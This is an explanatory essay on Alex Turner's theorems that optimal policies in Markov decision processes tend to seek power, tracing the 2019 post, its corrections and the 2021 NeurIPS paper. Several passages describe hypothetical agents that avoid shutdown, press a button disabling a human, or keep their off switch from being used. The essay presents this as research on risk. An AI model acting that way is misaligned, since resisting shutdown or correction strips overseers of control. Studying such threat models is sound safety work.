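# Alex Turner's "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs": the 2019 post, its correction, and the theorems that grew from it

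## What the post asked and how it defined power

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a December 2019 essay, Alex Turner asked whether agents with very different goals would tend to find it worthwhile to gain and keep power, and offered a mathematical answer. Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, posted the essay on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. The "MDPs" in the title are Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that moves from one situation to another by choosing actions. The essay was the plain-language companion to a technical paper, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) later published in a much changed, peer-reviewed form as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

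### The argument before the mathematics

The post builds on an older idea called instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in 2012. Power is the most worrying candidate for such a step. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and will pursue it for that reason. In his essay, Turner imagines three agents, one that wants paperclips, one that wants blue pixels on a webcam and one that wants people to look happy. All three do better if nobody switches them off or rewrites their goals and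 if they have more computers, though none of them values these things for their own sake.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already called these arguments "primarily philosophical" and built a toy formal model, but their result assumed that the agent's goal depends on "resources". Turner thought this was a large assumption and asked what a resource is and why the goal must depend on it. He wanted to start with only states and rewards and see whether something like resource-gathering emerged.

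In September 2019, while Turner was still working on the theorems, several well-known researchers argued publicly about the thesis. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an opinion piece saying that people conflate intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a tiny MDP in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy presses the button, even though the agent wasn't designed with a survival instinct. LeCun answered that only a foolish designer would leave out safeguards. Zador doubted that killing people would often be the best plan, and said the scenarios in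 which it was optimal were "probably close to a set of measure 0".

Russell and Zador could both have been right. Russell gave one example, which was valid as he set it up, while Zador made a claim about how common such examples are but had no way to count them. Turner measures this by fixing the environment, assigning probabilities to the goals an agent might have, and asking how likely it is that avoiding shutdown is optimal. This does not answer LeCun's reply, since designers do not choose goals at random. In the technical paper, Turner answered that if most goals reward dangerous behaviour, a designer needs a specific reason to think the chosen goal is an exception.

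Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he came to the question while working on a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. The method penalises the agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. It worked in small experiments, but he did not know why the ability to pursue random goals should be related to damage that people care about. He looked for an explanation in small MDPs and found that the same structure was relevant to instrumental convergence. An anonymous researcher quoted by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the result in January 2020, saying it was nice "to finally have a formal model of this".

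### One essay, several titles

The essay was first titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest by Rohin Shah, listed it under that title at Christmas 2019, and Turner, under his forum name, used the same title in a follow-up of 20 December, TurnTrout (2019), *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Turner had dropped "Provably" by the time of MIRI's January newsletter, after Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that he had misread one of his theorems. He completely rewrote the essay in December 2020 and retitled it "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs", later changing "Robustly" to "Convergently". The current version is the rewritten text with some later notes, including a May 2023 warning in which Turner calls the essay practically irrelevant to alignment.

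Turner adopted "robustly" after the researcher Andrew Critch asked, "what, exactly, is doing the converging?" In the mathematics, certain actions are optimal for a given goal and environment, and nothing approaches a limit as agents learn or get smarter. Turner first tried "instrumentally robust", decided that it sounded like an agent being robust for instrumental reasons, and settled on "robustly instrumental". Other researchers did not adopt it. "Instrumental convergence" was in wide use and had its own Wikipedia page, so Turner gave in and used "convergently instrumental". He kept that word order because it is the action's usefulness that is common to many goals.

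### States, rewards and discounting

An MDP has states and actions. A state is a full description of the situation, such as the game screen in Pac-Man, Turner's example. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function represents one possible goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives for every time step it spends there. The discount rate γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy gives the agent the largest possible discounted total reward, which is the optimal value of the starting state.

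Turner's running example has five states. From *start* the agent can go to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*. *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are terminal states, so an agent that enters one stays there and collects its reward at every step. The agent collects the reward for *wait* once, as it passes through.

One example reward function gives 0.6 for candy, 0.1 for wait, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.3 for hug. The totals here omit the reward for start, which the agent gets whatever it does. At γ = 1/2, the candy route yields a total discounted reward of 0.6 and the route through wait to chocolate yields 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the candy. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.38, so the optimal policy waits, even though the goal is the same.

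### POWER

Turner suggested that people often use "power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. He pointed to a philosophical tradition that treats power as a capacity to bring about outcomes, and in the AXRP interview to the French *pouvoir*, which is both the verb "to be able" and the noun "power". The definition also helps explain what a resource is. Money is a resource in most places on Earth because it widens what a person can do, but it would do very little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

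A state's power is its optimal value averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. In the essay's examples, each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The randomness represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent itself knows its goal and pursues it perfectly, as Shah made explicit in the Alignment Newsletter.

The average optimal value is not yet a good measure. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the technical paper in its version of January 2020, adjusts it twice:

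POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (average optimal value at s − mean reward of a state)

The subtraction removes the reward of the present state, which the agent cannot change and which therefore does not measure its control. The remaining sum weights future rewards by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so even an agent with no choices would seem to have unlimited power. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per future step that an optimal agent can expect, with nearer steps counting for more, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

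Under this definition, an agent that can follow only one path has POWER equal to the mean reward, here 1/2. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there. Delay lowers POWER. If the agent must first walk down a corridor, its POWER at the entrance is a weighted average of 1/2 and its POWER at the far end, and the longer the corridor, the closer that average is to 1/2.

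The paper also explains why older measures of power are inadequate. Counting the states an agent can reach doesn't distinguish between two small environments that Turner compares. The same states are within reach in both, but in one the agent can stay in a certain state for only a single step, while in the other it can choose whichever state gives more reward and stay there. Christoph Salge and colleagues define another measure, empowerment, as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes *n* steps later (roughly, how much the actions can determine the later observation). Somebody has to choose *n*, and the choice doesn't take the discount rate into account. In one of the paper's examples, empowerment jumps depending on whether *n* is odd or even. In a deterministic world with discrete states, it also reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable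 observations, so it has the same problem as counting states. The comparison slightly favours POWER, which is built from discounted reward, because it faults the other measures for ignoring discounted reward. That seems a fair standard for a theory about reward-maximising agents.

### Optimality probability, and the candy game in full

POWER is defined for states, but instrumental convergence is about actions, so Turner needed another quantity, optimality probability. An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. (The January 2020 paper has a closely related quantity, "optimality measure", which applies to whole paths.) When the essay says that "most agents" do something, it means the action has a relatively large optimality probability.

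Both calculations for the candy game use the expected value of the largest of n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. A single draw falls below x with probability x, so all n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ, and the largest draw has density n·xⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying this density by x and integrating from 0 to 1 gives an expected maximum of n/(n + 1). An agent therefore expects 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

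From start, the candy route's value per future step is the reward of candy. The wait route's value per future step is X, which equals (1 − γ) times the reward of wait plus γ times the larger of the rewards of chocolate and hug.

When γ is close to 0, X is practically the reward of wait. The agent picks the larger of two uniform draws, so its POWER is 2/3, and waiting is optimal for half of reward functions. When γ is close to 1, the reward of wait hardly matters. The agent in effect picks the best of three terminal states, so its POWER rises to 3/4. Two of the three are reached through wait, and all three are equally likely to be the best, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

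Values in between follow with little more work. Since the reward of candy is uniform, the chance that it falls below X is just X, and so the probability that waiting is optimal is the mean of X:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = (3 + γ)/6

POWER at start is the mean of the larger of candy and X. For a fixed X, that mean is (1 + X²)/2, and averaging over X gives 2/3 + γ²/12.

| γ | POWER at start | Chance that waiting is optimal |
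|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.650 |
| near 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

The two columns rise together, but they measure different things. Of the states the agent can move to, wait has a POWER of 2/3 and candy has a POWER of 1/2, whatever the discount rate. Waiting therefore leads to more POWER even when γ is almost 0, where it is no more likely than candy to be optimal.

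The option that gives more power can even be the one less likely to be optimal. TurnTrout describes a school-leaver who can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because all three careers remain possible. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two-thirds of the time, because it is the most direct route to two of the three careers.

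Both quantities also depend on the distribution of rewards. If only candy ever carried a reward, seeking candy would be optimal for nearly every goal, and we would learn nothing about the shape of the game. Turner assumed independent, identically distributed rewards to rule out such cases, and conceded that realistic tasks don't satisfy this assumption. Even under it, the choice of distribution matters. When Turner makes each reward either 0 or 1 in a game of the same shape, the probability that waiting is optimal is 7/12 at every discount rate. Waiting is still more likely than not to be optimal, but its probability no longer grows as the agent becomes more farsighted.

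### What it means to seek POWER

Turner's post defines power-seeking by comparing actions. At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks POWER relative to another if it leads to greater expected POWER. Suppose a clown steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Turner considers the question of whether the clown gained power badly posed, because taking the money sought POWER and burning it gave POWER up, and a single policy can do both in consecutive steps.

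Which of two states has more POWER can also depend on how patient the agent is. Turner imagines two flatmates who agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first gains short-term POWER and the second long-term POWER. In the technical paper's numerical example, one state offers two terminal states immediately and has POWER 2/3, while another offers three after a step of waiting and has POWER 1/2 + γ/4. The second has more POWER once γ exceeds 2/3, so whether moving towards it counts as power-seeking depends on how much the agent cares about the future.

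Most optimal policies do not hoard POWER. An agent at a crossroads could keep every road open by standing still forever, but that is optimal only if being at the crossroads is very rewarding. Consumers earn money and then spend it, and in the candy game an agent that waits goes on to take the chocolate or the hug, after which it has no choices left. The claim that optimal agents always gain or preserve POWER is therefore false. Turner needed a narrower claim that described the environments in which, for most reward functions, the optimal action is the one that leads to more POWER.

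## The first theorem, its correction and the 2020 rewrite

The first version of Turner's essay made the broader claim that optimal agents tend to seek power, without restricting it to particular environments. Part of the support came from a theorem that Turner had misread.

### Dividing POWER among futures

The theorem concerns whole futures, such as "wait, then take the chocolate and keep it". Turner divides the POWER of the agent's current state among the futures available from that state. A future's POWER contribution is the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by its average reward per step when it is optimal.

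In the candy game at γ = 1/2, taking the candy is optimal for 5/12 of reward functions and brings 3/4 on average in those cases, so it contributes 5/16. Waiting is optimal for the other 7/12 and brings 9/14 on average, so it contributes 6/16. The POWER of start is the sum, 11/16.

The January 2020 version of the paper, which Turner and colleagues later rewrote, includes Theorem 49, "Power is roughly instrumentally convergent", under the heading "Optimal policies tend to seek power". The theorem implies that, with uniform rewards, if one set of futures contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, it is at least 50 times as likely to contain the optimal future.

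The proof uses the fact that when a future is optimal, its average reward per step is at least 1/2, the mean reward of a state, and at most 1. Its contribution is therefore between half its probability of being optimal and that full probability. If set A contributes 100 times as much as set B, then A's probability is at least 50 times B's, because A's probability is at least A's contribution and B's contribution is at least half of B's probability.

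The theorem preserves only half the ratio, so it can't establish which move is more likely to be optimal when the difference is small. A reader asked Turner what happens if one move has only 1.1 times the power of another, and he answered that the move with more power then won't always be the more likely one. In the candy game, waiting is more likely to be optimal, but the theorem can't show this because the ratio of contributions is only 1.2.

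### What Shah and Kosoy noticed

The theorem is true but much less informative than Turner thought. A contribution includes the probability as a factor, so anyone using the theorem must already know the probability to calculate the contribution. In the candy game, we needed the 7/12 to get the 6/16. In the follow-up post, Turner conceded that the relationship was "a bit tautological" and softened the essay's language.

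Contributions to POWER also differ from POWER-seeking, which is the essay's subject. An agent seeks POWER by moving to a *state* that has more of it, and Theorem 49 does not cover the POWER of the states ahead. A future can contribute a lot to the agent's present POWER without leading through any high-POWER state.

The choice between college and trade school is a numerical example of this gap. If only the three careers have reward, and their rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, a very patient agent has a POWER of 3/4 at trade school, where all three careers are still open, and 2/3 at college, where two are. Going to trade school therefore seeks POWER, but TurnTrout calculated that going straight to college is optimal 2/3 of the time.

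In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave an example in which the difference between POWER and optimality probability can be made arbitrarily large. A gap year keeps every career open, but if nearly all careers require college, then nearly all agents should go to college immediately. One of the essay's readers compared POWER to a player's average performance across tournaments, and optimality probability to the number of tournaments won. In this comparison, trade school is like a player who often finishes second and so has a good average but few wins.

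The example depends on trade school carrying no reward. Under the essay's usual assumption, every state has its own random reward, so some agents would make the detour because they enjoy trade school. For a very patient agent, the detour is optimal when a year at trade school is worth more than a year in the best career. That happens a quarter of the time, so the share of goals for which going straight to college is optimal falls from 2/3 to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and college loses its lead. College regains its lead if trade school *is* the third career, where the agent can stay for good, because an agent that prefers to end up elsewhere then has no reason to pass through. In an appendix to the rewritten paper, Turner and colleagues describe a case in which almost no reward function makes the longer route optimal. In that case, the direct route is twice as likely to be optimal, even though it leads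 to less POWER.

### Counting terminal states

Turner knew of no errors in the proofs, and one of the other results avoids the circularity. Theorem 46 of the January 2020 paper covers environments in which every future worth choosing ends in a terminal state. As γ approaches 1, the rewards along the way stop mattering and the agent heads for whichever terminal state has the highest reward. If rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), each of *n* reachable terminal states has a 1/*n* chance of being the best, so the best one lies in any given group of *k* with probability *k*/*n*. A move that leads to exactly that group is optimal with the same probability, provided that no other move leads to any of its members. (The college example doesn't meet this condition, because trade school leads to the college careers too.) Anyone with a map of the environment can count its terminal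 states, so Theorem 46 avoids Theorem 49's need for probabilities known in advance.

Shah gave a similar account in the Alignment Newsletter of what Turner could still prove. In a version of Tic-Tac-Toe with random rewards, a farsighted agent is much more likely to play a game that fills the board, because the number of boards it can reach grows exponentially with the number of moves.

Shah liked the definitions of power and instrumental convergence but expected them to be hard to apply. The results depend on the assumed distribution of rewards and the layout of the environment. Real AI systems also won't be perfectly optimal or know their environment in advance. He still thought theorems about specific cases could provide "useful intuition". Shah later became a co-author of the paper.

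This modest verdict was fair given what was left, but Turner was more hopeful. In the follow-up, he saw "a pretty good chance" that a fully general theorem existed, showing that an agent starting from a given state tends to seek states that give it more control over the future. He planned to look for it after the holidays.

### The counterexample of December 2020

A year later, Turner abandoned the general theorem. After several hundred hours of work on the paper, he completely rewrote the essay during LessWrong's review of posts from 2019. In the new version, he states that seeking power is not always more likely to be optimal.

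Its counterexample has six states. From state 1 the agent can go up to state 2, where it stays forever, or right to state 3. State 3 leads to state 4, where the agent chooses between states 5 and 6, both terminal. Going right leads to more POWER at every positive discount rate, since the agent still has a choice to make. Turner argued that the example does not depend on his definition of power, because any reasonable definition must rank having a choice above having none.

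The rewards are IID but not uniform. The probability that a reward falls below *x* is *x*², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. At γ = 0.12, going up is optimal with a probability of about 91%, according to both the essay and the paper by Turner and colleagues.

That figure is wrong. The essay supplies the formula, and anyone can evaluate it by hand. Per future step, going up is worth the reward of state 2, and going right is worth

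Y = (1 − γ)R₃ + (1 − γ)γR₄ + γ² max(R₅, R₆)

Here R₃ is the reward of state 3, and so on. For a fixed Y, the chance that state 2's reward exceeds Y is 1 − Y², so going up is optimal with probability 1 − E[Y²], where E means the average over reward functions.

A single reward has mean 2/3 and variance 1/18. The larger of two rewards has mean 4/5 and variance 2/75. At γ = 0.12, the weights on the three terms of Y are 0.88, 0.1056 and 0.0144, so Y has a mean of about 0.669 and a variance of about 0.044. Adding the variance to the squared mean gives E[Y²] of about 0.491, so going up is optimal about 51% of the time.

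No discount rate yields the 91% figure. The mean of Y is never below 2/3, so E[Y²] is never below 4/9 and the probability never exceeds 5/9. It peaks at about 51%, near γ = 0.2, and drops below one half once γ passes roughly 0.43.

The counterexample still works, but narrowly. At γ = 0.12, state 3 has a POWER of 0.683 and state 2 has 0.667, but the move to state 2 is slightly more likely to be optimal. Turner's explanation is also sound. Going right mixes several rewards, which pulls the total towards the average of 2/3, and under this distribution a single reward beats 2/3 more often than not (5/9 of the time). With uniform rewards on the same map, going up is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ²/6, so the counterexample disappears.

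So the general claim is false, and no rule based only on the map can replace it, because the answer can change with the distribution of rewards. But a reader who remembers "91%" will greatly overestimate how badly the claim fails in this example.

### Two conditions under which more POWER wins

The rewritten essay replaces the general claim with two sufficient conditions, both of which assume IID rewards.

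One result is about terminal options and extends the counting argument of Theorem 46. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of terminal states, one larger than the other. When γ is close enough to 1, the action leading to the larger set is more likely to be optimal and also leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove a broader version for environments with chance events and loops of several states. Because the agent may never settle in one place in these environments, they compare how often it visits each state in the long run. The counting works only for options of the same kind, since a loop through three states yields the average of three rewards and does not have the same chance of being best as a single state.

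Turner illustrates the condition with Tic-Tac-Toe. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, the final board lasts forever, and every board has a random reward, so the usual idea of winning doesn't apply. In one position, five moves end the game at once, and a sixth continues it and can lead to five other final boards. For an agent that cares enough about the future, the sixth move has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% chance.

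The same count applies to shutdown. Turner uses a small grid from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, with 11 states in which the agent can remain. One of them is inescapable and represents being switched off. A very patient agent accepts shutdown only if that state has the highest reward, which happens for 1 goal in 11. If the agent will end up there unless it takes preventive steps, prevention is optimal for the other 10 in 11. Turner and colleagues add that this holds however complex the preventive steps are. That is right in the limit, although longer preparations require γ closer to 1.

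They also conclude that avoiding shutdown is favoured in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. This is harder to accept, because the 1 in 11 depends on how many states the modeller drew, and the argument works only if shutdown is a single state. If the modeller split shutdown into ten states, according to what the world looks like afterwards, and left the other ten states unchanged, shutdown would be optimal for half of all goals.

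The condition also depends on what the agent can do. Someone who must travel to a random point on Earth will usually start by driving to the nearest airport. Turner points out that the airport loses its special importance if they have a private jet that can fly anywhere.

The other condition works at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that going right opens up an exact copy of everything that going left opens up, plus something extra. Take any reward function that makes going left optimal, and swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right. Under IID rewards the swapped function is just as likely as the original, and it makes going right optimal. Going right must therefore be optimal at least as often as going left, and the extra options tip the balance. The same comparison shows that going right leads to more POWER. (In 2021 Turner extended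 this swapping argument and dropped the IID assumption.)

This result is stronger, but few environments satisfy its premise. Even the candy game doesn't, because an agent that takes the candy reaches its final state after one step, and no path through *wait* reaches a final state that quickly, so *wait* contains no copy of the candy route. Turner and colleagues also show a map in which both actions can reach the same final state. The theorem does not apply there because the two regions overlap, though the map's symmetry clearly suggests the same conclusion.

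In the paper's closing discussion, Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They note that real tasks are rarely fully observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not show that one agent's POWER comes at another's expense. They still expect that very farsighted optimal policies would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. That prediction relies on a judgement that the real world resembles the environments in the theorems.

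### Wentworth's review

The researcher John Wentworth reviewed the essay for LessWrong and called it excellent. He thought Turner had found a "basically-correct notion" of power and had used it to show that instrumental convergence is likely under a wide range of conditions. But he criticized the model because plain MDPs make it hard to discuss resources or agents competing for them. Each state in a plain MDP describes the whole world as a single unit, with no separate parts for money, land or a second agent, so any action that changes anything moves the agent to an entirely new state.

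Wentworth wanted to explain which features of the world *cause* instrumental convergence, and he sketched an explanation using a real-time strategy game. Such a game has a huge number of units and buildings, but players with enough resources can build or destroy any of them, so over long periods a few resource counts determine most of what is possible. More generally, things far away in space or time depend on only a few of the variables an agent can control nearby. Agents with quite different distant goals will therefore compete for the same few variables. He suggested modelling this with a network of linked variables instead of a list of states.

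Turner agreed with Wentworth. He compared his results to the Sylow theorems in group theory, which help mathematicians infer much about a group's internal structure from the number of its elements but don't help them find that number. Similarly, Turner's theorems apply once somebody knows enough about the layout of an environment, and he thought people would want such theorems even when they lacked that knowledge. He also saw some appeal in a measure of power that doesn't depend on how one divides the world into parts.

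The comparison is apt, but accepting it means conceding a lot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had assumed that goals depend on resources, and Turner had set out to explain why resources matter without that assumption. His definition explains that something is a resource because having it raises POWER, but not why energy and money so often do this in our world. Wentworth's sketch at least begins to explain that.

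### Is keeping options open good news?

Another commenter objected to Turner's interpretation of the mathematics, not the mathematics itself. Turner had shown that keeping options open tends to be optimal, described this as seeking power, and concluded that there was reason to worry. The commenter wrote that one could instead describe it as avoiding irreversible changes, and people would then agree and feel reassured about corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The commenter did not think this description was better, but argued that theorems which fit both descriptions should not change anyone's mind very much.

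Turner answered with a tree-shaped environment in which only the final states give reward. At each fork, the branch with more final states is optimal for most goals. But every agent ends in one final state with no options left, so an optimal agent only postpones its irreversible choice. He agreed that people should not rely too heavily on the results, but his reason was different. He pointed out that they are about optimal policies.

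His answer deals with the reassuring version as far as the agent's own options go, but POWER measures only what the agent can still do. An agent that disables its off switch keeps its own options open while permanently removing one from the people who wanted to use the switch. The commenter's broader point still stands, because the theorems do not establish whose options shrink when the agent keeps its own. Turner and colleagues left that question to future work.

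## The 2021 symmetry argument, the NeurIPS paper and the dispute over its scope

Both conditions in the rewritten essay assume IID rewards, an assumption that few real goals fit. Turner tried on and off for half a year to remove it. In June 2021 he announced that he had succeeded, using the same swap of states used in the proof of one of the IID results.

The technical paper had by then changed a good deal since it first appeared, on 3 December 2019, as "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power". An early version stated as a result that such agents will usually acquire resources. *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a podcast episode announcement, reproduces a later abstract, under the new title, that limits the claim to "neutral" distributions of reward. Turner, Logan Smith, Shah, Critch and Prasad Tadepalli wrote that version. The seventh version, dated 1 June 2021, contained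 the symmetry argument and reduced the claim about resource acquisition to a conjecture. Turner and colleagues published the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Swapping rewards between states

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by shuffling which state gets which reward. Turner's new claim is about the reward functions within each orbit, and the candy game illustrates it.

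Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so that only the three terminal states matter. The earlier example gave them rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, which can fall in six ways:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | take the candy |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | take the candy |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | wait |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | wait |
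| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | wait |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | wait |

Waiting wins four times out of six, and the particular numbers don't matter. Start from any arrangement in which candy is strictly best. Swap the rewards of candy and chocolate, and chocolate becomes strictly best, so the agent should wait. Swap candy with hug instead, and hug becomes strictly best, so again the agent should wait. Different starting arrangements lead to different results, and chocolate and hug can't both be strictly best, so no result turns up twice. Every arrangement that favours candy therefore brings with it two that favour waiting, and waiting is optimal for at least 2/3 of every orbit. (If rewards tie for best, the share can only be higher.)

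The fraction was also 2/3 under IID rewards, but there it was an average over all goals and depended on how an observer thought the goals were drawn. With the symmetry argument, it holds separately for each reward function and its rearrangements.

The general argument reuses the swap from the 2020 essay, in which action A makes available a copy of every future that action B does. Suppose a reward function makes B strictly better than A. After the swap, the copy of the best B-future under A earns what that B-future used to earn. Each B-future now earns what its copy under A used to earn, which was less than B's best. So A is strictly better under the swapped rewards. The swap turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so at least as many members of the orbit favour A as favour B.

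Turner compared this to a game of Minesweeper in which, for every tile, either that tile or its mirror image hides a mine. Whatever method a player uses to pick tiles, either that method or its mirror image will hit a mine at least half the time, even if the player has good reasons to click only on the left.

The same reasoning applies to an observer's beliefs about the goal, since one can shuffle a probability distribution in the same way as a single reward function. An IID distribution does not change under any shuffle, so it is the only member of its orbit and must itself favour the larger set of options. The old theorem is therefore a special case of the new one.

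The argument can't identify which member of the orbit is an agent's actual goal. Suppose an observer is certain that the agent values only candy. The orbit of that goal has five members, one for each state that could carry the reward. A patient agent takes the candy in one case, waits in two (chocolate and hug), and is indifferent in the other two. Twice as many cases favor waiting as favor taking the candy, but the observer should still expect the agent to take the candy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their counting gives each rearrangement equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Shah made the same point with a shopper. A supermarket offers more than a bookshop, and every book-lover has a counterpart who loves food, but this matters little if we already know that the shopper likes books.

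Turner removed the IID assumption from the theorem, but anyone who uses the theorem to make a prediction has to assume something much like it. LeCun's objection that designers choose goals deliberately still applies.

Turner tried to narrow this gap with a result about simple goals. A simplicity prior gives more probability to reward functions that a short program can compute, halving the weight with each extra bit of program. Adding instructions that find and apply the right swap turns a program for a goal that makes closing off options optimal into a program for a goal that favours keeping them open. If these instructions add *k* bits, the goals that favour keeping options open have at least 2⁻ᵏ times the total probability of those that favour closing them off.

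With *k* = 15 that factor is 1/32,768, so the guarantee is weak. Turner at first believed that *k* did not depend on the environment, but he later corrected this. The program has to contain a description of the environment before it can search for a swap, so *k* grows with the environment's complexity. He still thought the true probability was far higher than the bound, because many swaps would each add to it, but he didn't prove it.

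### The published theorems

Turner and colleagues give "most" a precise meaning. One quantity is at least as great as another for most distributions if every orbit contains at least as many distributions that make it strictly greater as distributions that make it strictly smaller. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because the two groups can be equal in size. Each main theorem therefore has a second part: the reverse statement is false if the larger set contains an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function.

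One theorem extends the exact-copy condition from IID rewards to most reward distributions. For these, the action that opens up the copy is at least as likely to be optimal and leads to at least as much POWER, again at every discount rate. The theorem has side conditions, which mainly stop the agent from returning to the choice or reaching the same states by another route. In the paper's example, going left and going right each lead to a pair of neighbouring states. On the left the agent can stay in only one of the pair and must leave the other after one step, while on the right it can stay in either. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the left-hand state where the agent can stay has a POWER of 7/12, and its counterpart on the right has 2/3.

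Exact copies are rare, so the main theorem uses a weaker condition, which concerns only how often a policy visits each state in the long run. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns. Then, for most reward functions, an agent maximising average reward does at least as well by ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

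The shutdown result follows from this. If an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then any given one of them is the wrong place to settle for most reward functions. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without stopping there. But it can't leave shutdown, so if it tends to end up elsewhere, it must tend never to enter. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where being caught leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns.

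The accepted version of the paper proves the case of an agent that maximises average reward. Such an agent gives no weight to anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. The June version made a stronger claim, about policies that remain optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Turner said that this claim also holds but takes a little more work to prove. The accepted version shows that an action which strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so just below 1, but it leaves the corresponding step for optimality to future work.

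The earlier caveats about full observability and optimal policies still apply, and the environment must also be finite. An appendix loosens the optimality assumption for POWER, though not for the theorems. Turner and his coauthors note that some policy would have a given person buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the person has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example, one branch leads easily to two terminal states. The other leads easily to one, and to two more through a pair of actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more practical power on the first branch, though ordinary POWER is higher on the second. With uniform rewards, its practical power at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach the three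 easy states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

Turner added a practical limitation. Designers usually write rewards in terms of features, such as a score or a distance, and a shuffled reward function may be impossible to write in those terms. In that case, the theorem counts some rearrangements that nobody could give the system as goals.

### Does POWER depend on how one describes the world?

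One forum commenter pressed two objections over many exchanges. The first began with a sales chatbot for which each state is the full text written so far, including anything the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window. No two conversations lead to the same state, so the states form a tree that branches the same way everywhere. Under IID rewards, every state therefore has the same POWER, whatever is happening to the customer or the company.

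The commenter argued that one can do this to any environment by adding a log of the agent's past actions to the state. In the candy game, suppose the agent also has two buttons that, in a terminal state, only add an entry to the log. However many steps one looks ahead, half of the reachable states then lie beyond *candy* and half beyond *wait*, and the two halves have the same structure. Waiting is therefore optimal for as many goals as taking the candy is, rather than for 2/3 of goals.

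Turner accepted the calculation and agreed that most goals in the logged environment don't favour any particular kind of action. The commenter found this absurd, because a record that affects nothing shouldn't eliminate instrumental convergence. Turner explained that the log adds an enormous number of new goals, which can reward any sequence of actions. Goals that don't depend on the log favour the same actions as before, but they are now a tiny fraction of the total. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice because the goals people give to machines have a lot of structure.

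That explanation is correct, but it narrows his claim. "Most goals" means most of a list of goals, and that list depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. Turner's expectation about practice relies on knowledge of what sort of goals people choose, which the theorem doesn't provide.

He also said that a log which keeps recording after the agent's destruction is supernatural. A security camera in the room couldn't do this, since a destroyed agent leaves nothing for it to film. The commenter answered that in a deterministic, reversible world one can usually work out every past action from the present state, so a sufficiently detailed state already contains the log. This argument fails for destruction, because the destroyed agent's choice of "action" no longer affects the world, but it works better for confinement. A robot locked in a box still moves, and each movement leaves a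 trace, so by this count it has as many futures as a free robot.

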